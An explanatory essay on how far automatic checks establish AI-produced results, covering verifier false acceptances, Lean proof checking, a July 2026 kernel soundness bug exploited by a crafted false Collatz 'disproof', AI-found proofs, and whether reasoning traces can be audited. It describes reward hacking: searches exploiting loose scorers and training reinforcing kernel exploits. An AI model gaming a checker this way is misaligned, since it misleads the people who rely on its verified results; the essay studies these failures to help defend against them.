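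Yudkowsky thought in 2022 that the concepts inside GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were already likely to be utterly alien. Christiano called this overconfident, since a model that learns by predicting human text might pick up much of how people think. Hubinger suggests that Olah's curve may fall because it assumes an unaided human reader, and that a person with AI assistance might keep up. But that person would have to judge whether the assistant's explanation was correct, so Hubinger's answer works only if explanations are easier to check than to produce. Christiano and Wentworth disagree about whether they are.

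## What an automatic check does and does not establish

The rules of Go determine exactly who has won a game. Most verifiers are less exact and accept some attempts that don't do what their designers wanted. Training rewards those attempts just as it rewards real successes.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes an attempt that doesn't solve the task, and a false rejection when it fails one that does. A program that compares text, for example, might falsely reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". False rejections slow training and can discourage valid but unusual ways of answering. False acceptances are usually worse, because they teach the model to do the wrong thing.

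False positives matter more when correct solutions are rare. Suppose a model makes a million attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt and 1% of the wrong ones.

| Attempts that are correct | Correct attempts accepted | Wrong attempts accepted | Accepted attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
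| 0.01% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |

The same verifier is good enough for easy problems but nearly useless for hard ones. For 99% of the accepted attempts in the last row to be correct, the verifier could accept only about one in a million wrong attempts.

Training makes this worse. In Mroueh's idealised analysis, training doesn't change the relative odds of rewarded attempts, so true and false successes become more common in the same proportion, while unrewarded attempts disappear. A model trained on problems like those in the last row would end up with a nearly perfect training score, because it would pass the check almost every time, but it would solve the task only about 1% of the time.

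A real model could do even worse. One trick may work on all the hard problems, even if each needs its own solution, and a model that learns the trick on one question will tend to use it on others. More optimisation also finds rarer flaws. If one attempt in ten million exploits a flaw, a thousand attempts will almost certainly miss it, but a billion will hit it about a hundred times.

### From answer keys to proof checkers

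Verifiers differ in how much of an attempt they check. Final-answer matching checks the least, so a model can earn the reward with a lucky guess or invalid steps. In the artificial-language experiment, for example, the copy of the model that imitated accepted attempts learned many shortcuts that broke the rules.

Unit tests run a whole program, but only on selected inputs. A program that is wrong on one input in 100 will pass 20 randomly chosen tests 82% of the time. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes a stronger check in the slides for a talk, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026). An AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input. But the proof did not cover the Lean runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found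 a bug* describes how testing a verified version of zlib on unusual inputs revealed a buffer overflow in the runtime, an error in which a program goes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

Numerical scorers measure an object the system constructed, such as an arrangement of points. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve to search for such objects. They covered 67 problems, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). On some of these problems, the search exploited loose scoring instead of finding a better construction.

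A small allowance for rounding can let a search pass an automatic check without solving the intended problem. Suppose a scorer treats two distances as equal if they differ by less than a billionth. A search for arrangements of points with many equal distances can put all the points within a billionth of one another, and every distance will then count as equal. A designer who anticipates this can prevent it by using exact arithmetic or by requiring a minimum distance between points.

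Proof checkers inspect every step. David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B" (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). Checking such a list requires no mathematical judgement. Lean's kernel, the small component that every proof must pass, does the same kind of work with more complicated rules. It is the strongest verifier of the four, but it too accepted a false proof in July 2026.

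### Four questions about a Lean proof

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to interpret the phrase "checked in Lean" in a blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He sets out four questions to ask, especially when AI wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the Lean proof valid?

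The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all four tests, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For many other recent results, nobody has yet run all four.

#### Matching the statement

Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It defines the statement that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. The real theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. The statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the definition, because a false statement can be well formed.

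If a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem mistakenly allows zeros, nobody can prove it, so a failed attempt might expose the mistake. But a system rewarded for either proving or disproving the statement could submit three zeros as a counterexample and collect the full reward without learning anything about Fermat's theorem.

Mistakes can also make a statement too easy to prove. If someone accidentally requires n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number meets the condition, so the statement is vacuously true and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

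A competent reader can spot the zeros in two lines of code, but some statements are far longer. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Human experts check Mathlib's more than 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). The library does not yet include all the definitions the Hodge conjecture needs.

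#### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification theorem lists them: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, 16 more infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof took about 100 mathematicians and more than 500 articles.

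In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines, which its staff and dozens of AI agents produced in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work exposed many small errors in the published arguments. The team also had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from those arguments. This is good evidence that a proof checker can find problems that expert readers have missed or left uncorrected.

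The statement itself is harder to check. Its file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions. When Xena published the post in November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

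The proof is evidence that the definitions are correct, because many possible mistakes in them would have made the theorem false. If the code defined one sporadic group incorrectly, the real group would usually be missing from the list, and the list could not be proved complete. But a definition that is too broad would not make the theorem false. At the extreme, a definition that every simple group satisfied would make the list complete and the theorem trivial.

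To rule out such mistakes, someone has to check that each entry describes the group it is supposed to. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the sporadic groups and eight infinite families, and proves facts about them, such as their sizes and simplicity. A proof that Tau Ceti's definitions give the same groups would be much stronger evidence that the entries are correct than a quick reading of the code.

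#### OpenAI's October release

Some of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October have a more basic mismatch between the paper and its code. Buzzard counts 290 with Lean code, and in about 38 of those (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself.

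OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so these are not cases where Lean wrongly accepted a proof. A reader would be mistaken to take "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has verified the headline result". OpenAI has also retracted three papers because of a sign error, but those papers had no Lean code. Buzzard has no particular reason to expect the remaining Lean proofs to fail his tests, but nobody has finished running the tests on many of them.

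#### Compiling the code and comparing the statements

A very large proof can be difficult to compile. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, about five times as many as Mathlib. When the company asked Buzzard to look at it, his computer ran out of memory. He could say nothing about the proof until Anthropic let him use a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because a Lean file can run other programs while it compiles and could in theory delete his files.

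Successful compilation still leaves the question of what the code has proved. A file can change Lean's notation so that a familiar line means something else. It can also contain "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks:

| Check | Main problems it adds protection against |
|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | An unfinished proof of the theorem itself |
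| List of the axioms used | Unfinished proofs or invented axioms anywhere the theorem depends on |
| lean4checker | Code that adds theorems without passing them through the kernel |
| comparator, with several kernels | Altered statements, malicious code and bugs in a single kernel |

The manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For those it recommends a tool called comparator. A person first writes a trusted file containing the theorem's statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem matches, including every definition it uses, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms.

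Comparator's check is not enough when a solver must supply an answer as well as a proof. Suppose a challenge asks for a value, True or False, and a proof that this value is equivalent to a famous conjecture. A solver could give the conjecture itself as the value, which would make the proof trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself. According to Lean's documentation for comparator, such answers must therefore always go through another check, possibly by a person.

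### The kernel bug of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, which he had produced with AI help. It contained no "sorry" (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was not a valid proof.

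De Moura explained the bug in a postmortem dated 1 August, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. It involved inductive types, which programmers define by listing the ways to build their members. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list. In a nested inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another one, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees.

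To handle a nested type, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the data didn't use a parameter, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked it. The false proof used an invalid expression as such a parameter and derived a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same method could have "proved" anything.

Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the invalid expression, but the proof used a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a small example and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. De Moura stresses that the bug was in the software and not in Lean's underlying logic.

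#### Why a second checker did not catch it

Developers have written several independent kernels for Lean, so that a mistake in one should not appear in the others. If two checkers each accept one bad proof in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one bad proof in a million.

Nanoda, the main independent checker, did examine the expression that Lean's kernel had skipped. However, a version of nanoda only a week old had a different bug that made it accept the invalid expression, so the proof passed both checkers. The one-in-a-million calculation assumes that flawed proofs run into bugs by chance, which isn't true of a proof built to exploit two bugs at once. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug before the Lean bug became public, so the current version would have rejected the proof.

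Copied code also reduces independence. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the fault because its treatment of inductive types came from Lean's own kernel. Comparator was vulnerable too, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). Independence helped in a different case, described in Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*. Several versions of the official kernel accepted a set of definitions that led to a contradiction, but checkers that derived the relevant rule instead of relying on the one in the file rejected it.

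#### How likely AI is to exploit such bugs

De Moura expects more cases like the Collatz proof, and Openwall (2026) quotes him as saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". They are also becoming good at finding them. A week before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026).

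There is less evidence that AI systems look for such bugs on their own. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not seen an agent try to exploit Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. The Collatz proof was partly a publicity exercise for Kumar's company, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post about a bet. Anyone who reviewed the proof, including Anthropic's Claude, could tell that it was cheating. The bet is about whether a false Lean proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny within a year.

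Breitner's observation is reassuring about the agents people use today, but less so about future training. If a system earns reward whenever a kernel accepts its proof, and it produces an exploit even once, training will make that exploit more likely, whether or not the system intended to cheat.

The best remedy is a checker that has itself been proved reliable. Breitner created one, called con-leche, in the months after the kernel bugs came to light. Assuming standard set theory, its proof shows that it cannot accept a false statement. This addresses both implementation mistakes and doubts about Lean's logic. People still have to trust the tools that feed proofs to the checker, and no checker can verify that a statement is the one they wanted to prove.

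### The human work that remains

A proof checker makes it unnecessary for people to read the proof, but someone still has to read the definitions. At one line a minute, the classification's 5,600 lines of definitions would take about 93 hours to read, while the 43.1 million lines of the proof would take about 360 years of full-time work.

The reader needs to look for added assumptions, changed quantifiers and weaker conclusions. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which describes the formalisation of a major result in quantum computing, includes an audit procedure that checks for these mistakes by comparing each statement in the original paper with its Lean version. Changing a quantifier can mean replacing "for every number" with "for some number", which may turn a deep theorem into a trivial one.

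Added assumptions are a risk even when the AI system does excellent work. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days formalising nearly the whole manuscript. On the second day, this revealed gaps that several AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But a later check against the manuscript found that two branches of the main theorem relied on extra assumptions that nobody had derived from the paper's own. Lean had correctly accepted a theorem that was weaker than the one in the paper, and removing the extra assumptions took further work.

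Readers who want to learn from the written proof also need to compare its argument with the Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish finding any Lean proof of a statement from faithfully translating an article's argument into Lean. An AI system can do the first by changing the argument until Lean accepts it. They report that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is still true, but Lean's acceptance does not show that the written argument works.

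Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than determining whether any given program will stop, which no procedure can do for every program. This worst-case result rules out a perfect automatic translator for all mathematical text, but people or AI systems may still be able to translate an ordinary paper correctly. AI could also help with the comparison, for example by testing a definition on small cases, as the three zeros test the false version of Fermat's theorem.

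Checking what definitions mean takes more work when one formal result builds on another. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes combining the classification code with another large repository to formalise a theorem about the Monster, the largest sporadic group. Guu uses the term "semantic debt" for what builds up when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. Successful compilation does not show that definitions have their intended meaning, but checking them is slow and laborious, so it is tempting to rely on compilation alone. Definitions also need to be checked again after updates, since an update can change what a theorem means while the whole library still compiles.

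## Whether people can understand the methods afterwards

When a computer accepts a proof that nobody understands, people may come to understand it within a few years, or it may stay opaque. Recent cases from mathematics, computer science, chess and Go differ widely in how much people now understand and how long that took.

### A proof released without a paper

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value, and thousands of published results depend on his conjecture being true.

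On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release included a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, but no paper. The code ran to about 17 million lines with almost no comments.

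Alpöge wrote in the note that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He had drafted a prose version with Claude but thought it unfit to publish. The draft is about 60,000 pages long, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day. In the note he gave the length as more than 250,000 pages, but he admitted three days later that this figure was a joke, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

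Checking the code went much faster. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled it by noon on the day of its release, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it passed all four of Buzzard's tests. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran separate checks, described in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. One of them used nanoda, the independent checker, to go through everything the theorems rely on, 1,484,729 declarations in all, and turned up no errors.

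The critic Nielsen still argued that the proof was empty, because the code defines a condition with a geometric name as "True", so anything satisfies it. Schiller (2026) built the whole archive from source, which took 52 hours, and answers this objection in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*. The trivial condition does appear in the proof. But suppose a certificate has two parts, one stating "True" and the other stating that 5 = 2 + 3. Anyone who uses the certificate to conclude that 5 = 2 + 3 relies on the second part, so the first does no harm. Schiller found no step in the Riemann proof that draws information from the trivial condition, although the search could have missed some indirect uses.

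Nielsen was wrong about the logic, but understandably so, because people reading unfamiliar code rely on the names of its definitions, and here a name suggested geometry that the code did not contain. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł made a different complaint to Quanta Magazine. He accepted that symbols which follow the rules form a valid proof, but said that the question in mathematics is "why?" and that the release "doesn't answer it at all".

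### The argument in outline

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, counting the points on a curve in a finite number system. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, where a zero of multiplicity ten counts as ten. If such a polynomial has a zero of multiplicity ten at every point of the curve, the curve has at most 100 points, and a higher multiplicity at the same degree would give a tighter bound.

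Mathematicians take derivatives to find a polynomial's multiplicity at a point, meaning how many times it vanishes there. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it was unclear what multiplicity could mean for the ordinary primes. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function attached to one group into a function attached to another. For a sum over the primes up to x, the chain has about √x links, or about a million when x is a trillion.

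*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps:

1. **The estimate.** The theta lifts, together with several other theories, give an upper bound for certain sums over primes. After subtraction of the expected value, a sum up to x is at most about x^0.5, with an exponent that can come as close to 0.5 as needed. The bound holds across arbitrarily late ranges of x.
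2. **From sums to zeros.** A zero with real part 0.6 would make such sums swing up and down by roughly x^0.6. At a trillion, x^0.5 is a million and x^0.6 is about 16 million, and the gap keeps widening. The swings would eventually break the bound, so no zero can have real part 0.6, or any other value above 0.5.
3. **Reflection.** The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2. A zero at 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6, so there are none on that side either.

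A student of analytic number theory could follow the second and third steps. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

### Two weeks of explanations

Volunteers first tried to shrink the code. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese report on the effort, they found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code and that the rest builds tools, many of which are established theories that Lean's library lacked. Deleting everything the theorems did not use would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the volunteers never got the reduced version to compile.

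On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, published a complete rewrite. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000, with documentation for human readers. An ordinary computer can build the compact edition in an hour or two, but the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it proves exactly the same five theorems.

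Explanations in ordinary mathematical language have come almost as quickly, but the short ones leave out the hard part. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version a day later. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the main estimate, then reduces that estimate to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), dated 2 December, gives a much shorter derivation but also leaves the central arithmetic bound unproved.

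*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) sets out to prove everything. It follows Sernau's arrangement, relies only on published mathematics and never refers to the Lean code. It is at least 550 pages long. Lean's check of the theorem does not cover Liu's written steps, which specialists will need time to check.

Within two weeks mathematicians went from no readable account to a published outline, several partial guides and one full-length text, far faster than anyone would have expected from 17 million lines of uncommented code. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Having a complete text is still a long way from having a community of people who know the argument well enough to adapt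 it.

### A human manuscript on the same problem

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page manuscript in which Alessandro Masullo of Stanford proposes a proof for a somewhat wider class of functions. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that the work was "all human, with no AI" and that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been examining it for months. Masullo had started twelve years earlier and had hoped to spend another year on revisions.

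Readers using AI found errors within eight hours, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a Chinese news report. IANS (2026) reported Vakil as saying that Masullo would have to resolve the reported problems before mathematicians could accept the proof. Number 10's blog post *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quoted Conrad describing the manuscript as "undergoing major revision". Many number theorists were already cautious because an earlier attempt by Masullo had not held up. As of late November, the manuscript was an unfinished draft that might or might not lead to a second proof.

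Masullo wrote for human readers, so they could quickly find places where the argument seemed to fail, but after months of expert attention nobody knows yet whether the whole argument works. By contrast, people knew within two days that the theorem in Alpöge's proof was true, but they could not explain why.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists understood another result much more easily. In the problem 3-SAT, there are n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the possibilities takes 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods had reduced this, but only to 2 raised to a smaller fixed multiple of n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no method could do fundamentally better.

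A refutation needs an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. For example, √n grows more slowly than n/10. Both equal 10 with 100 variables, but with 10,000 variables √n is 100 and n/10 is 1,000.

OpenAI released a refutation by its AI on 26 October 2026, with a Lean proof. Anthropic published another in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

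The result was probably easier to understand because it was an algorithm. A reader can work through an algorithm by hand on a small example and see what each stage does, which nobody can do with a chain of a million theta lifts. Specialists had also been designing algorithms for 3-SAT for decades, so they had names for many of the steps such an algorithm might use. Two companies had published refutations, so readers who found one obscure could consult the other.

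A simpler proof is better evidence of understanding than a successful check, because someone who leaves out a step normally has to know that it isn't needed. But this evidence is weaker now that people can have an AI system shorten a proof, as Sernau's team did.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A chess program that learned by self-play produces moves and evaluations without explaining them. Any ideas behind them are spread across the numbers inside its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of these ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to people.

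They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned only towards the end of its training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's internal values that distinguished the chosen line from the others.

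Suppose two of those values are (3, 1) along the chosen line and (1, 1) along a rejected one. Multiplying each pair by (1, 0), entry by entry, and adding the results gives 3 for the chosen line and 1 for the rejected one, so (1, 0) might represent the reason for the choice. The real vectors have thousands of entries and must give the chosen line a higher sum at every step. Among the vectors that do, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero.

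Most vectors found this way are useless, since they fit only a single position or represent something players already know. Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier copy of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. They then tested it on others. To count as teachable, a concept had to help the copy more than practice on random positions did. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
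- **Novelty.** They recorded the network's internal values for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1%.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The novelty filter is fairly weak because it shows only that a pattern is less typical of human games, and players may know an idea well but rarely get to use it.

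Four grandmasters then tried to find AlphaZero's move in puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's analysis, and finally they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues give percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
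| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one puzzle the natural move is to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens the defence of Black's king so much that in one variation White can safely give up the queen for two lesser pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and called the bishop move clever.

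Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one. Schut and colleagues suggest that people prioritize principles such as getting the king to safety, and that AlphaZero weighs them differently.

All four players improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles out of 52, and the fourth player solved only one more. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. No grandmasters practised on ordinary positions for comparison, although the researchers had included that control when they taught the network. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's, and players sometimes mentioned its move in their notes but chose another. The study is reasonable evidence that the world's best players can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but it provides little evidence about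 how many they can learn or whether weaker players could learn them.

### Professional Go players

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move the program would have chosen. If the two figures were 52% and 55%, the player's move was three percentage points worse than the program's.

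By this measure, professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived in 2016. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and those moves became more strongly associated with good decisions.

Some of the improvement could come from copying. A professional can memorise a program's usual openings, and a memorised move counts as new if nobody had played it in an earlier professional game. The scoring also favours copying, because a player who imitates a program will score well even where the program is wrong, as KataGo was about rings of stones.

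But players can memorise only so many positions. Even with just three sensible choices at each turn, there would be about 3.5 billion possible sequences of 20 moves, so professionals soon reach positions they have never studied. To play those well, they must have learned something more general from the programs, such as which kinds of position to aim for. Improvement in the middle of a game is therefore better evidence of judgement than improvement in the first few moves. The timing of the improvement doesn't prove that programs caused all of it, because other parts of professional training may have changed in the same years.

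Unlike readers of a proof, Go players could set up any position, try a move, and see within seconds how the program would respond. By trying thousands of moves this way, they could develop their own concepts without anyone having to extract the program's.

### Why some methods were easier to follow

The raw length of a formal proof is a poor measure of how hard it is to understand. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring a proof's size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. A proof can use a concept from the library without spelling it out. A proof can also become shorter if its author notices a recurring pattern and names it.

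This fits the Riemann case well. Most of the 17 million lines built tools, many of which were already in the number theory literature but not in Lean. If the prose version is divided in the same proportions as the code, the final argument takes up about 4,000 of its 60,000 pages. Sernau then rewrote the code to be more than 200 times shorter. Much of the original length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude had written it, not from what the proof required, as Alpöge had suspected.

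The second obstacle, which shortening does not remove, is that much of the material is unfamiliar to any one reader. The Riemann proof draws on theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, among other subjects. Each subject has its experts, but few people know them all, and Alpöge says that he does not. Even when all the background is already published, each reader can still face hundreds of pages of unfamiliar mathematics. The unit distance proof combined fewer subjects, and nine specialists shortened it and explained where each part came from.

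AI systems can write some of the explanations, but the results depend on what people ask for. According to commentary quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), even experts found most of OpenAI's October papers hard to read. One reader asked Claude for a better-written version of a paper on the unique games conjecture, another problem in complexity theory, and got one. The same family of models produced Alpöge's unreadable 60,000 pages and, within days, helped Sernau and Rubinstein write accounts that people can use. At least some of the obscurity therefore came from a lack of effort on exposition rather than the models' inability to explain.

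An explanation written by AI also needs checking, but a proof assistant cannot check whether a paragraph describes the proof's main idea correctly. Rubinstein therefore lists what the guide assumes and which parts come from the Lean code, so readers know where to be careful.

That kind of work takes expert time, and the Riemann hypothesis attracts more of it than almost any other problem, so the speed with which people have begun to understand its proof is close to a best case. Most of the 722 articles that OpenAI published in October concern questions that only a handful of specialists follow, and explanations of them are unlikely to draw large audiences.

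## Whether reasoning learned from outcome rewards can be read and audited

People wrote guides to the Riemann proof after Alpöge had found it with Claude. A reasoning trace, by contrast, is produced while the model works, so it might show an auditor how the model reached its answer. That would be especially useful for systems people must rely on repeatedly, because one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

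To be useful for auditing, a reasoning trace has to be legible, meaning that a reader can follow and check it, and faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. A student who copies an answer and then invents a derivation has written something legible but unfaithful, while a mathematician's private notes may be faithful but unreadable to anyone else.

### Why outcome rewards do not guarantee a readable trace

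Suppose a model tries eight times to add up the primes below 20, and two attempts reach the right answer, 77. One lists the primes and adds them in order. The other switches between languages and repeats itself. Both get a reward of 1, so training reinforces the muddled attempt as strongly as the clear one.

Outcome rewards indirectly favour text that helps the model solve the problem. If a model can't do a sum without writing down running totals, attempts that include the totals will succeed more often, and training will make them more common. But text that helps the model may not help a reader, and the reward doesn't favour such text on problems the model can solve without writing anything. Reasoning traces look human mainly because the base model learned from human text, and training can gradually make them look less human.

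*The unintelligibility is ours*, an online discussion, quotes OpenAI's o3: "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One commenter doubts that this is an efficient private code, since such a code would have little reason to repeat a word. They think o3's writing drifted because nothing rewarded a humanlike style. Another comment compares some models' traces to personal notes. The difference matters because an auditor could learn to read shorthand, but meaningless filler has nothing to decode.

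### Mixed languages in R1-Zero

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without examples of readable reasoning, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages.

To make R1's reasoning easier to read, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples written in a conversational style. It then added a language reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that are in the target language. If a correct answer scores 1 and the target language is English, a correct trace with 600 English words out of 1,000 scores 1.6, and a correct trace entirely in English scores 2. A wrong answer reasoned entirely in English scores 1, less than either correct trace.

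DeepSeek reports that the language reward slightly reduced performance. In its comparison, mathematics scores held steady and coding scores fell a little. The reward only counts words, so fluent English unrelated to the answer would earn it in full.

*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) points out that DeepSeek did not report how common the mixing was or which language the traces drifted towards. The study used the same training algorithm on several languages and found that traces reverted to the language that dominated the model's original training text. Performance fell sharply in languages with little training text, and people who ask questions in those languages may get reasoning they can't read. The result also suggests that a model that changes language may be returning to the dominant language of its training text rather than moving towards the "non-human-like" reasoning DeepSeek hoped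 for.

### A disputed test of R1's legibility

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 study by Jozdien, reported that many of R1's reasoning traces were gibberish, which is a much more serious problem. The study tested R1 three times on each of 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, without the multiple-choice options. GPT-4o scored the traces, giving higher scores to less legible ones.

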